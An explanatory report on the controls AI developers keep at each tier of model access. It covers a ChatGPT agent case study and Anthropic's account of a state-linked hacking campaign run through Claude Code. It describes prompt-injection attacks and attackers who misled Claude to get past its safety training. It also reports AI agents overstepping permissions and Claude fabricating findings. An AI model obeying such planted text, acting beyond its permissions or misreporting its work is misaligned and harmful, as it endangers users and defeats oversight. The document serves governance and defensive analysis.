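# What AI developers can still control at each tier of model access

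## How access to a model is graded and what a developer can control

AI companies let outsiders use their models in several forms. The most familiar is a chat window on the company's website. At the other extreme, the company publishes the trained model's files, which anyone with suitable hardware can download and run. Between these are paid connections for programmers, services that retrain a model on a customer's own examples, and special arrangements for researchers. The company that trained the model (the developer) has some way to limit it in each form, but the methods differ, and some are much weaker than others.

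Limits on a model that only writes text mostly concern what it will write. Now that developers connect models to web browsers, file systems and command lines, they also need to limit what a model can access and how long it can act without supervision.

### The parts of a working system

A language model is stored as a large file of numbers called weights. During training, a computer repeatedly adjusts the weights against examples until the model's output improves. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and change it. Running the model is called inference, in which a computer applies the weights to input text and produces an output.

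An application programming interface, or API, lets one program send requests to another. When a developer sells access to a model through an API, the customer's software sends text to the developer's servers and gets text back, while the model's weights stay on those servers.

A model's text has no effect on the world until something acts on it. In a tool call, the model outputs a short structured request, such as the name of a search function and the words to search for. Software called the scaffold carries out the request, returns the result to the model as new input, and keeps the model going from one step to the next. An AI agent is a model in such a loop, pursuing a goal with little or no human oversight.

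Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples, usually to adapt it to one task. Safety training uses the same methods to make a model refuse harmful requests and stay within its limits. Both change the model's weights, so later training can undo the effects of earlier training.

### Access tiers and the scales that rank them

An access tier is the way outsiders get a model, and five tiers cover most of what developers offer. A chat application gives people a finished product. An API with tools lets customers build their own products and connect the model to other software. A fine-tuning API lets customers train a private copy of the model on their own examples without receiving the weights. Research access gives selected outsiders, such as safety evaluators, something the public does not get. Publishing the weights lets anyone download the model itself.

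Much of the vocabulary for the middle of this range comes from *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022). Shevlane starts from the idea that a trained model is both information, in the form of a file that people can copy and share, and a tool that people can use. A developer can let people use the tool in controlled ways while keeping the file, an arrangement Shevlane calls structured access.

A developer needs two sets of controls. Use controls govern who may use the model and for what, and they can be part of the software or of the procedures around it. For example, a developer that doesn't want its model used for medical diagnosis can remove medical text from the training data, or it can vet users and refuse those who want diagnoses. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from altering or rebuilding the model to get around the use controls, which would otherwise last only until someone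 removed them.

Shevlane uses DialoGPT, a Microsoft chatbot, to argue that a developer can't publish most of a model and hold back only the dangerous part. Microsoft worried about offensive output, so it released the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users couldn't generate anything without that code, but those who found a substitute online could use the model without restriction. Shevlane thinks the problem is general, because no level of disclosure of practical know-how permits only the good uses. The developer also can't take back information it has released, or stop recipients from passing it on.

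The standard objection is that controlling access concentrates power in the developer. Shevlane accepts that it does by default, but answers that governments or independent bodies could set the rules of access. He adds that publishing a model lets each user do as they like with it but doesn't give them a say in how others use it. His answer seems right, though it depends on outside governance that someone would have to build.

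*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) looks at systems that developers announced between 2018 and 2022 and sets out six levels of openness, from fully closed to fully open. Outsiders can audit and study a more open system more thoroughly, but its developer finds the risks harder to control. At one of the levels, staged release, the developer releases a system on a schedule. OpenAI released GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months, studying misuse as it went. A developer can also lose control of the schedule, as Stability AI did when the weights of its image generator, Stable Diffusion, leaked 12 days after the company began hosting it.

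The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with advice from experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, includes a similar table with seven options. The table omits the staged level, splits the fully open level by whether the licence restricts use, and gives fine-tuning its own row.

| What outsiders get | Level in Solaiman | Option in Bengio and colleagues | Access tier |
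|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Fully closed | Fully closed | None |
| Access that widens over time | Gradual or staged | No row | Changes by stage |
| A finished application | Hosted | Hosted access | Chat application |
| Requests from their own code | Cloud-based or API | API access to model | API with tools |
| Training of a private copy | Part of the API level | API access to fine-tuning | Fine-tuning API |
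| The weights | Downloadable | Open-weight | Published weights |
| Weights, data and code | Fully open | Two rows, with and without use restrictions | Published weights |

Research access has no row because it describes who gets access, and could sit at almost any level. *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance* (Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson, 2024) handles this by splitting access into three parts: the aspect of the model someone can reach (weights, outputs, training data), the style of access (querying, inspecting, fine-tuning, modifying), and the group the person belongs to. Kembery and colleagues accept that a spectrum improves on "open versus closed", but warn that it can suggest that uses and risks grow steadily along it. It isn't obvious whether a researcher who can inspect a model's inner workings but not retrain it has more access than a customer who can retrain it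 but not look inside.

A model's openness is also a poor guide to who can use it. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) separates availability, whether a developer has released something, from accessibility, whether people can do anything with it. It grades accessibility on resourcing (hardware and money), technical usability (such as interfaces and skills) and utility (such as languages and input length). Anyone may download Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, but running it locally takes at least eight Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $200,000 at the prices the paper used, excluding servers. Using GPT-4, whose weights OpenAI keeps, takes an account and a fee per request. By this measure, the closed model was easier to access, for good and bad purposes alike. Distillation weakens the hardware barrier, though, because it can produce smaller models that run on a personal computer.

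None of these schemes ranks tiers by how much control the developer keeps over tools and autonomy. The early schemes left this out because Shevlane's main example was GPT-3, a text generator, and Solaiman's systems mostly produced text and images. But the 2026 table has the same gap. Because it ranks access by openness, its API row covers both a customer who wants a paragraph translated and one who has connected the model to a company's servers and left it running overnight.

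### What a model can do and what it can reach

The missing dimension is a model's affordances, the term in the literature on AI agents for the tools, permissions, connections and resources that let it act on the world. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), a study from the evaluation group Apollo Research, separates permissions from affordances. It classes capabilities and propensities (what a system is able and inclined to do) as intrinsic to the system, and affordances and permissions as extrinsic. Affordances are the resources and opportunities in the system's surroundings through which it could affect the world, and permissions are the authorisations to use its capabilities through them.

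A model's ability to write competent database commands is a capability. A live connection to a hospital's patient records is an affordance, and a login that allows reading but forbids deletion is a permission. A model with this login can still write a command to delete a table but can't execute it through that login, and imposing this limit requires no retraining.

Stix and colleagues focus on extrinsic factors because researchers still understand poorly which capabilities and propensities lead to a loss of control, whereas anyone deploying a system can list what it connects to. For each affordance, they recommend asking whether the task needs it, working out every action it would make possible, and then cutting permissions to the minimum, a principle security engineers call least privilege. They also worry that future advanced systems might persuade poorly informed users to grant more permissions.

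Papers differ in how they use "capability" and "affordance". *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025), a governance framework for agents, treats an agent's components and design as its affordances and reserves "capabilities" for the actions it can carry out by itself with the tools it has, such as running code or altering permissions. Taking away a tool removes a capability under that definition, but under the one in Stix and colleagues it removes an affordance and leaves the capability intact. The second usage suits questions about access better because it separates what training put into the weights from what someone attached afterwards.

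Regulators also draw this distinction. According to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI has developers examine sources of risk beyond a model's capabilities, including its propensities and affordances. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* cites tool access as its example of an affordance.

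More affordances do not always make a system more dangerous. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that extra resources may be irrelevant to a task or may be used to check and monitor the system. But they can make a test of the model alone misleading, because an outside service may carry out an operation that the model could otherwise only describe. The same work notes that operators widen a system's role over time and systems may obtain further resources, so the limits in force on the first day are incomplete evidence of the limits in force later, and someone has to keep enforcing them.

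### Seven controls

Shevlane, Solaiman and the later authors mention many measures. Sorted by what the developer acts on, they come down to seven.

- Tool selection is the choice of which tools and connections the model gets. A developer might offer web search and leave out the sending of email.
- Run limits cap how much or how long a model works before it must stop, or before a person must approve the next step. OpenAI capped the rate at which outside users could request pictures from its image generator DALL·E 2. A session that ends after an hour is a run limit too, and one aimed more directly at autonomy.
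- Visibility of traffic means that the developer can see what goes into the model and what comes out. Shevlane's example is a firm that has promised to build a chatbot for mathematics questions only: the developer could notice from the prompts if the firm quietly made it more general.
- Live filtering checks inputs or outputs while the model is in use and can block them. The checking usually falls to a classifier, a separate model that sorts text or images into allowed and forbidden. It might, for example, stop an answer containing instructions for making a toxin before the user sees it.
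- Trained behaviour is what safety training has put into the weights. A model that declines to write a phishing email, whatever software surrounds it, shows this control at work.
- Customer selection decides who gets access at all. Google's cloud service for image analysis could recognise the faces of a fixed set of celebrities, and Google restricted which customers could use the feature.
- Withdrawal or update takes a model or feature away, or replaces it with a corrected version. Meta took down the public demonstration of its science model Galactica within three days, after people had pointed out risks such as disinformation.

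The seven controls depend on one another. A classifier can block only text that passes through it, so live filtering needs some visibility of traffic, even if only a machine sees it briefly. Customer selection does little if the developer cannot tell customers apart. Trained behaviour is the exception, because it is part of the weights and stays with them when they are copied. How well it survives when someone else trains the model further is a separate question, and researchers call this property tamper resistance.

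Several of the controls also require developers to judge what counts as harm. Developers judge this differently, and they may set a control badly even when they have firm control of it. Solaiman reports that Stable Diffusion's filter mainly caught sexual images and let violence and gore through. She also warns that filters on socially sensitive topics can block whole identity groups.

### Whose computer runs the tools, and whose holds the weights

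Two questions settle most cases of whether a developer can use these controls or can only ask others to respect them.

A developer's control depends partly on whose computer runs the tools. A hosted tool, such as a web search or a code sandbox (a sealed-off environment for running programs), runs on the developer's own servers. The developer's software carries out the model's request, so the developer can refuse, record or cut short the action as it happens. With a customer-run tool, the customer's software acts on the request instead. The tool may be a calculator or a program with full rights over a company network. The developer receives only the customer's description of the tool, the text of the request, and whatever result the customer's software sends back.

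Control also depends on whose computer holds the weights. If the developer runs the model, every prompt and answer passes through its machines, and it can change the model for everyone at once. Bengio and colleagues contrast this with published weights, where anyone can keep a copy, nobody can recall all the copies, and the developer cannot make users adopt a fix. Shevlane looked at ways to lock a model that runs on a user's hardware, such as encrypting the weights or making the model fail if someone alters them. He judged this difficult compared with keeping the weights on the developer's own machines.

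A model may run in the developer's data centre while its tools run on a customer's laptop. The developer then has full control over the model but little over what it acts on. Sometimes a third company, such as a cloud provider, holds the weights, so the question of whose computer is involved needs a separate answer for each control.

### Technical, contractual and legal enforcement

When requests to a model pass through the developer's servers, the developer can enforce a limit technically by configuring those servers not to perform the forbidden action. For example, a model without an email tool cannot send email for any user.

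Developers can also restrict use by contract. Terms of use and licences state what customers may do, and the Responsible AI License goes further than most by attaching conditions on behaviour to the model itself. Stable Diffusion and BLOOM, a language model from the research collective BigScience, both use this type of licence. The model's owner has to pursue violations, which Solaiman notes takes time and money and is hard with downloadable systems because the owner cannot fully monitor how people use them.

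Legal enforcement rests on public law, which binds people whether or not they have agreed to it. Some American cities, for example, have banned the police from using facial recognition. Law can also bind developers, as California's Senate Bill 53 does by requiring them to identify, respond to and report critical safety incidents, including loss of control.

Contractual and legal enforcement both depend on somebody noticing the violation, identifying who committed it, and having the power and will to act, usually after the harm. The threat alone may be enough to deter a careful, identifiable company with assets, but it does much less against an anonymous user in another country. Only technical enforcement works without finding the violator, since it applies to every request, including those nobody looks at.

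Attackers still get past models' safeguards at a high rate, although the rate has been falling, according to Bengio and colleagues. Developers therefore increasingly layer safety training, input filters and output filters. A hard limit on the tools a model can use is more reliable than a classifier's estimate of intent, but it works only if the surrounding software has no vulnerabilities.

Many measures combine several kinds of control. When a developer bans an account, the contract sets the rule, monitoring flags a suspected violation, and a server rejects the account's later requests. This block is technical and immediate, but it stops only users the developer has already caught. People with access can also share their credentials with people who have none, as Solaiman observes of restricted releases in general.

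## A chat application: ChatGPT agent

OpenAI released ChatGPT agent in July 2025 on its ChatGPT website and apps. A user described a task in ordinary language, and the model worked on it using a computer that OpenAI ran. *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) gives the example of shopping for a Japanese breakfast for four. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the safety report published with the product, the agent had a web browser, a terminal for running typed commands and code, and connectors that linked it to the user's accounts on services such as Google Drive.

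OpenAI owned the model, the scaffold and the tools, and designed the interface where users followed the agent's work. A chat application gives the developer more places to intervene than any other access tier. OpenAI has since replaced ChatGPT agent with ChatGPT Work, which is more autonomous, so the case also shows which limits OpenAI kept after a year of competition and better models.

### From a request to a payment

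Suppose a user asks the agent to book a flight and a hotel for a conference, taking the dates from her calendar.

Her request counted against a monthly allowance. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, the product's help page, lists 40 messages a month on the Plus plan and 400 on Pro, along with limits on simultaneous tasks. Only the message that started a task counted, so the cap limited how many tasks she could start but did little to limit how long each one ran. She could also schedule a task to repeat, but each repeat counted, so a daily task would use about three quarters of the Plus allowance.

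The model may refuse the task. OpenAI trained it to decline certain tasks, including gambling, purchases of regulated goods and transfers between financial accounts. In tests it refused 97% of forbidden financial tasks such as gambling, but only 89% of high-stakes ones such as account transfers. Operator, OpenAI's earlier browsing agent, had refused 98% of the high-stakes tasks when it ran on the o3 model. Booking travel is allowed, so the agent reads her calendar through a connector and opens an airline's website.

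From here on, the agent does all its clicking in a browser on OpenAI's machines. OpenAI blocked a list of websites in both the browser and the connectors. If the agent writes a small program to compare fares, it runs the program in the terminal, where OpenAI allowed only requests that download images or certain datasets, such as official government ones. Because of this limit, an attacker who tricked the agent into running a malicious program would have trouble using it to send out the user's calendar.

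When the airline asks for a password, the agent pauses and gives her control of the browser. OpenAI takes no screenshots while she types. If the agent then needs her email account to find a booking code, "watch mode" turns on for the rest of the task and pauses the agent whenever she becomes inactive or leaves the conversation.

Before paying, the agent should show her what it is about to buy and wait for approval. Afterwards, OpenAI keeps the conversation, browsing history and screenshots unless she deletes them. Authorised staff can look at them when investigating abuse, and the company can suspend her account.

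Ordinary software applies the blocklist, the terminal limits, the caps and watch mode, so they work regardless of the model's output. Refusals and confirmations depend on the model itself. OpenAI trained the agent to request confirmation before a purchase, but if it failed to do so, it could presumably have completed the purchase anyway.

### Measured rates for confirmations and planted instructions

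OpenAI found that the agent asked for confirmation before 91.0% of the actions that called for it, about the same rate as the two versions of Operator. OpenAI considers this an underestimate because many of the recorded failures were errors in the test itself. For critical actions, the rate was 100% for financial transactions and for changes to who can open a document, and 99.9% for high-stakes messages. OpenAI didn't report how many trials it ran for these figures, so the agent could still fail on rare occasions even where it scored 100%. The agent also passed all eight manual tests of whether it would share sensitive data by mistake.

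Confirmations guard mainly against the agent's own errors. Prompt injection is an attack in which someone plants instructions in material the agent is likely to read. A hotel review might contain an instruction to look up a password reset code in the user's email and send it to another site. OpenAI tested the agent on four sets of such cases and counted how often it ignored the planted instructions.

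| What the planted text tried to do | ChatGPT agent | Operator on GPT-4o | Operator on o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divert the agent or extract data, on synthetic pages in a text browser | 99.5% | Not reported | Not reported |
| Divert the agent, in scenarios from human attack testing, in the visual browser | 95% | 82% | 89% |
| Leak data already in the conversation | 78% | 75% | 80% |
| Make the agent fetch private data and then leak it | 67% | 58% | 75% |

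The last row is the worrying one, because the agent failed in a third of the cases and did worse than the o3 version of Operator. The examples were deliberately difficult, so the rate on ordinary web pages should be far lower. The tests also covered the model alone, without the filters, confirmations and network limits around it. OpenAI published no matching figure for the whole system, so it is hard to say how much protection those layers added. The results do explain why OpenAI wanted limits that don't depend on the model's judgement. It even switched off ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations for the agent, so that planted text couldn't be used to extract anything from it.

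Resistance has improved since. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the security company Gray Swan tested the current flagship model on 1,810 attacks. Gray Swan estimated an 8.5% chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds, compared with 27.0% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The test differs from those of 2025, so the results aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones. An 8.5% chance might still be enough for an attacker who can plant text on many pages for free.

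### Why OpenAI treated the launch as "High" in biology

The Preparedness Framework is OpenAI's policy for models that could contribute to severe harm. A model reaches the "High" level in biology if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent could do this, but it applied the High level as a precaution. Its earlier models were already close to the threshold, and the company reasoned that several small improvements could together push a model past it.

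The test results were mixed. The agent did no better than earlier models on 350 questions about troubleshooting virology experiments, and *ChatGPT Agent*, ailabwatch's independent reading of the system card, describes its performance as similar to that of past models like o3. The agent improved on tasks where searching helped. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, chose ten very hard questions that depended mainly on finding the right scientific literature. The agent answered four, while o3 averaged 1.5. On tasks that didn't need many sources, SecureBio found the agent roughly level with o3. So the increase in risk seems to have come largely from the agent's skill at research, which it could not have used without its browser.

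Because the agent was labelled "High", OpenAI had to put several safeguards in place before release. It trained the model to refuse all help with biological weapons and to withhold detailed, usable instructions for research that could be used for good or harm. It also added two classifiers. A fast one decided whether a passage concerned biology, and if it did, a slower reasoning model decided whether the user could see the answer. This system checked every user message, call to an outside tool and final answer.

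The first classifier caught 96% of biology-related content. The second caught about 84% of the dangerous material in a deliberately hard test set, which included attacks that had beaten an earlier version. About a third of what it flagged in that set was harmless. OpenAI knowingly accepted these false positives, which mostly affect legitimate biologists.

In addition to the classifiers, OpenAI had staff who could ban accounts and, in extreme cases, notify the police. OpenAI tested this process by running two days of its own testers' traffic through it. The system flagged every active tester for human review, and staff banned the accounts. This was an easy test, since professional attackers working intensively leave more evidence than someone who asks one careful question a week. OpenAI also started a bounty for researchers who found ways past the biology safeguards, and set up a team to fix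 the problems they reported.

The UK government's AI Security Institute found seven attacks that worked across many questions in early versions of the agent, and OpenAI patched them. The institute had access to the policy text and the classifier's reasoning, which an ordinary attacker would not have. FAR.AI, a safety research group, found the agent more resistant than comparable models but warned that its defences relied so heavily on monitoring that the monitor could become a single point of failure.

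OpenAI also gave people without biology training two quizzes on producing dangerous agents. On one quiz, the average score was 44.7% without ChatGPT agent and 50.5% with it. The averages on the other quiz were about the same. The study was only large enough to detect a large effect, so it can't rule out a moderate one.

### What remains in late 2026

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Work in July 2026. It can work on a project for hours, run tasks on a schedule and act across connected apps, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026). Its cloud browser does the same job as the old agent's browser, but OpenAI restricted it more tightly at first. The July version of OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* describes a browser that can open only public pages and cannot sign in or make payments, so a trip booking would have stopped at the airline's login page.

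That restriction lasted less than seven weeks. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT signs in to your accounts now and stays signed in* dates the change to 25 August. The revised version of OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* describes a secure form that passes the password to the remote browser without showing it to the model. The user then stays signed in until the session expires, so a later task can start in her account without her involvement.

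| Limit | ChatGPT agent | ChatGPT Work |
|---|---|---|
| Location of the browser | OpenAI's servers | OpenAI's servers, or the user's computer with the desktop app |
| Access to websites | Blocklist | By default, the user approves each new site |
| Signing in | User takes over the browser | User fills in a secure form, and the session persists |
| Payments | After confirmation | After confirmation |
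| User's presence | Required on sensitive sites | Not required between confirmations |
| Usage | Fixed number of messages a month | Varies with the amount of work |

The biggest loss is user supervision. OpenAI doesn't mention watch mode for the cloud browser, and it advertises that a task can continue after the user closes her computer. She now needs to be present only when the agent asks for something, so more depends on it asking at the right moments.

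Results for the newer models show how much this depends on the scaffold. OpenAI tested them in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions. GPT-5.6 Sol made unauthorised transactions 38.0% of the time without a written policy on when to ask for approval, and 7.4% of the time when the scaffold supplied one. For GPT-6 Astra, the rates were 6.8% and 4.3%. The policy did not reduce Astra's rate of leaking data, which was 4.3% without it and 4.5% with it. OpenAI designed these cases to invite mistakes, so the results are weak evidence of everyday error rates. Still, a developer that owns the scaffold can make sure it always supplies the policy.

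OpenAI has also added checks that do not rely on the user. According to OpenAI, a process called Auto-review uses a second model to examine important actions involving connected tools before they happen. OpenAI also monitors all of Astra's tool use for signs that the model is exceeding its instructions. Notebookcheck reports that these checks sometimes slow or stop harmless work. OpenAI may also warn users whose conversations trigger several flags for biological or cyber risk, though it says that a warning alone doesn't mean it has found a violation.

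Website owners also have some control. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting*, the cloud browser cryptographically signs its requests, so a site can verify that a visit comes from ChatGPT. Sites can also block automated visitors.

Time limits remain weak as a safety measure. Android Authority's *Bad news* (2026) reports that OpenAI brought back five-hour usage limits for Plus subscribers in August to manage its computing resources, but did not apply them to the more expensive Pro plan. In late September, OpenAI launched "dots", agents that run continuously and have a time budget to guide how long they work. In one test, OpenAI gave a dot a series of related tasks with shifting permissions. Doubling the number of tasks in the middle of the series from five to ten raised the share of runs with a moderate overstep from 8.6% to 19.7%. None of the oversteps was severe,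 but the result suggests that capping session length would help somewhat.

### Doing by hand what the agent may not do

One objection to these limits on action is that the model can still do the thinking while the user carries out the blocked steps herself. If the agent refuses to transfer money, she can open her banking app and do it. If the terminal can't upload a file, she can copy the agent's program to her own laptop and run it there. On this view, action limits protect honest users from accidents but barely hinder malicious ones.

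The objection is right about single acts, but much less convincing when the harm depends on speed or scale. A fraudster may get good advice from the model but still has to fill in ten thousand forms personally. Delay also gives the developer time to notice the misuse. In its analysis of biological threats, OpenAI expected that an attacker would have to keep questioning the model for weeks or months, and identified the steps where failure would slow the attacker considerably or end the attempt. The experts it consulted thought the agent might compress days of research into minutes for people with laboratory experience. Without that help, such a person would lose days, perhaps many times over. These are expert judgements, and nobody measured the delay.

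Slowing a user down does little to prevent harm when the information itself is dangerous. Someone with complete written instructions can follow them without the agent, so OpenAI screens what the agent writes about biology as well as what it does. A user can also open several accounts, which OpenAI counted among the weaknesses an attacker might exploit. It tries to stop banned users from returning.

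### Connected accounts and outside software

Each account a user connects gives the agent more to read and more ways to act. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists settings that range from asking the user every time to allowing all supported actions without a prompt. OpenAI doesn't offer the loosest setting as a general default, but it may be available for a single app. A saved approval can't override OpenAI's safety checks or the connected service's permissions. OpenAI can't recall an email after the agent has sent it through a connected account.

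Through the desktop app, ChatGPT can also work in the background on the user's own computer, clicking, typing and moving files. OpenAI controls only its own app on that machine.

Outside software could bypass even the app. A subscription login identifies the paying account but does not by itself prove that a request came from the developer's own application. A program that used such a login to call the model directly could leave out the approval screens and the confirmation policy. It could also turn the model's text into actions automatically, thousands of times a day. The user would no longer be doing anything by hand, which would remove the delay that makes limits on action worthwhile.

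The developer would still control the model's training, the classifiers on its servers and its usage caps, and could still suspend the account, much as it can with customer-run tools. It can also prohibit the practice. OpenAI already forbade users of ChatGPT agent to bypass its rate limits, restrictions and other protective measures. To enforce such a rule by technical means, a developer has to distinguish its own application's traffic from a good imitation.

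## Tools run by the customer: the espionage campaign that used Claude Code

Customers who buy API access write their own software, and the developer expects them to connect the model to tools they choose. In September 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, discovered that a group of hackers had connected Claude to tools for breaking into computer networks. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which runs on the customer's computer. Anthropic could examine the traffic and close the accounts, but it couldn't control the machines that carried out the attacks.

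### How a tool call works

A tool call begins when the customer's software sends the model a task and a list of tools. Each entry gives a tool's name, a description in ordinary words and the inputs it needs. A customer might describe a weather tool as taking the name of a city and returning a forecast. The model receives only this description, not the tool itself.

The model then either answers the user or writes a request for a tool, in a fixed format that ordinary software can read. Its response ends there, and the model does nothing more until another request arrives.

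Next, the customer's software reads the model's request and may run a program immediately, ask an employee for permission, or ignore it. The software then sends the result back to the model as text, and the model either answers or requests another tool. An agent on a long task may repeat this loop hundreds of times.

The developer's servers do the customer's part of this work when the tool is hosted, as with the terminal in ChatGPT agent, but a customer-run tool does it on a computer that the developer may know nothing about.

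Developers have good reasons to offer customer-run tools anyway. A bank is unlikely to move its records to an AI company's servers so that a model can search them. An honest customer can also set tighter limits than the developer could, because it knows which records matter and can give the tool a login that can't delete anything.

### What the developer sees

Suppose a firm's server has run out of disk space. The firm asks a model to free some up and gives it one tool, which runs typed commands.

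| Step | What passes through the developer's servers | What the developer can't see or stop |
|---|---|---|
| The firm sends the task and describes the tool | The task and the description | What the tool really does, and whose server it runs on |
| The model asks for a list of the largest folders | The request | Whether the firm's software runs the command as written |
| The firm's software returns a list | The list, as text | Whether the list is complete or true |
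| The model asks to delete a folder of old logs | The request, which the developer can still block | The deletion, once the request has left |
| The firm's software reports success | A short confirmation | What was in the folder, and whether anyone has a copy |

The developer's last chance to prevent the deletion comes just before it sends the model's second request. A classifier could block the request then, but it would have to decide from the text alone. A command to delete old logs looks the same whether a firm is doing routine maintenance on its own server or an intruder is trying to destroy evidence on somebody else's.

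The tool's description doesn't prove what the tool does. A customer could describe a tool as a calculator and have it do something else. In many APIs, the customer's software also resends the whole conversation with each request, so it can change the record of what happened earlier.

The developer can still stop the model's part in the work at any step by refusing the next request, because the loop can't continue without another response from the model. Refusing doesn't stop a program that an earlier request has already started, and it doesn't undo completed steps.

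A developer could withhold tool calls from customers it doesn't trust, but a tool call is only text in a convenient format. A customer could instead ask the model to write commands in an ordinary answer and have software run them. Tool selection was one of OpenAI's most dependable controls over ChatGPT agent, but a developer has very little control over which tools customers connect to a model themselves.

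### The campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a campaign by GTG-1002, Anthropic's name for a group it believes the Chinese state sponsored. The group targeted about 30 organisations in several countries, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the intrusions succeeded.

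The hackers built their own scaffold around Claude Code and connected it to their tools through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for linking models to other software. Most of the tools were ordinary open-source programs that security professionals use to test networks with the owner's permission. The group mainly wrote code to join these programs together. Anthropic therefore had no special tool to take away, since anyone could download the same ones.

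Several copies of Claude worked at the same time on different targets and kept track of their progress over several days. They surveyed the targets' systems and looked for weaknesses. After a break-in, they sorted the stolen data by its value as intelligence. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work.

People chose the targets and approved the most important steps. Claude needed their approval to move from surveying a network to breaking into it, to use stolen credentials on other systems, and to decide which data to take. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while the human operator spent two to ten minutes. In another, Claude spent two to six hours extracting a database, while the operator spent five to twenty minutes.

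If the shorter times in each example belong together, and so do the longer ones, people contributed only about 3% to 5% of the working time. Anthropic attributes 10% to 20% of the total effort across the campaign to people, so they presumably did a larger share of the work outside these two tasks, such as setting up each operation.

The approval points resemble those a safety team might recommend for an honest company's agent, with a person deciding before the agent does anything serious. Here the attackers made those decisions. Human oversight on a customer's machine serves the customer's aims, whatever they are.

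Claude also often exaggerated its findings and sometimes made them up. For instance, it claimed to have obtained credentials that did not work, and it presented publicly available information as an important discovery. The operators had to check its results, which slowed them down. Anthropic considered this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks, although it was describing the models of 2025.

### Detection and response

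Claude's safety training should have made it refuse, but the attackers misled it about the purpose of the work. Trained behaviour has this weakness when customers run the tools, because the model has to judge a request from what the customer tells it and cannot independently check who owns the target network.

Live filtering had a similar difficulty. Anthropic reports that each task looked legitimate on its own. Security professionals routinely scan networks for weaknesses, so a filter strict enough to block each of these tasks would probably block many honest customers too.

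Anthropic eventually detected the attack because the activity was so sustained. At its peak, the group made thousands of requests, at several operations per second, which is far too fast for a person typing. Being able to see the traffic was therefore the control that worked best, because Anthropic could consider many requests together. Anthropic doesn't report when the campaign began, so readers can't tell how long the group operated before anyone noticed.

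Anthropic spent the next ten days working out the extent of the operation. It banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations where it thought appropriate, and worked with the authorities. Accounts it had not yet linked to the group could presumably have kept working during those days.

The bans cut the attackers off from Claude but not from the networks they had already entered. Anthropic found evidence that the group had given other teams access to some of these networks, and those teams wouldn't have needed Claude to use it. Only the victims could close those entry points, so Anthropic's warnings probably helped them more than the bans did.

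Anthropic could not set run limits on the attackers' machines. Claude Code normally prompts the customer for approval before it runs a command, but the customer can turn these prompts off. Anthropic can cap requests on its own servers, and a stricter cap might have slowed the group. But it would also have slowed honest programmers who run several agents at once, and the group could have spread its work over more accounts.

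After the campaign, Anthropic improved its classifiers for cyberattacks and began developing systems to detect autonomous attacks earlier. It also started work on better ways to investigate large operations spread across many accounts. The report doesn't include measurements of how well these changes work.

### Doubts about the evidence

Some security researchers were unconvinced by the report. Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, told Ars Technica that he doubted attackers could get so much more out of these models than everyone else could. Kevin Beaumont criticised the report for not including indicators of compromise, which are technical traces, such as network addresses, that let other organisations check whether the same group has attacked them.

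Beaumont's criticism is fair. The report names no victims and gives no evidence for blaming the Chinese state. It also doesn't define "tactical work", so the figure of 80% to 90% is hard to interpret. Anthropic based that figure on the speed, volume and pattern of requests. It shared information privately with authorities and industry partners, but outsiders can't use that to judge the public claims.

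Tentler's objection is weaker. Most of the intrusions apparently failed, and Claude made up some of its results, so the attackers' experience with it may not have been very different from other users'. The attackers also put considerable work into a scaffold that kept the model working, which most users don't do.

The evidence has gaps partly because of the access tier. Anthropic says it can see only how people use Claude. Most of what it knew about the victims' networks must have reached it as text from the attackers' software or as claims by Claude, some of which were false. Anthropic says its investigation confirmed the successful intrusions, but it doesn't explain how.

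Anthropic has stronger evidence about events on its own servers, such as the requests it received and the accounts it banned. The conclusions about which controls worked depend mainly on this evidence, so they would hold even if Claude did only half of the work.

In the report, Anthropic also argues that it should keep releasing models that people can misuse in this way because the same abilities are crucial for defence. It says its investigators relied heavily on Claude to analyse the data from this case. That is a good example of defensive use, but it doesn't show that the benefits to defenders outweigh the help to attackers.

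Anthropic has continued to publish such cases. Malpedia, a catalogue of malicious software and the groups behind it, tags the company's September 2026 misuse report with 37 labels of the same type as GTG-1002. The number could reflect more misuse, better detection or both.

### Withdrawal from a business customer: OpenAI and Cursor

An AI developer can quickly ban a hacker who uses a false identity, but it takes longer to withdraw access from a large company with a contract, as OpenAI found with Cursor.

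Cursor is a code editor with a built-in AI agent, and its users can choose between models from several developers. SpaceX, the rocket company that also owns the AI developer xAI, completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor on 14 August 2026. Two weeks later, OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying its models to Cursor. OpenAI explained in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that it could not be confident SpaceX would keep to its terms of service, pointing out that Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, had admitted under oath that xAI had broken those terms.

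OpenAI's contract with Cursor gave OpenAI a limited time to cancel after a change of ownership. OpenAI chose the longest notice the contract allowed and proposed to end access on 12 November, 76 days after the announcement. Cursor could have chosen an earlier date, according to Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition*. OpenAI also decided not to provide Cursor with any future models.

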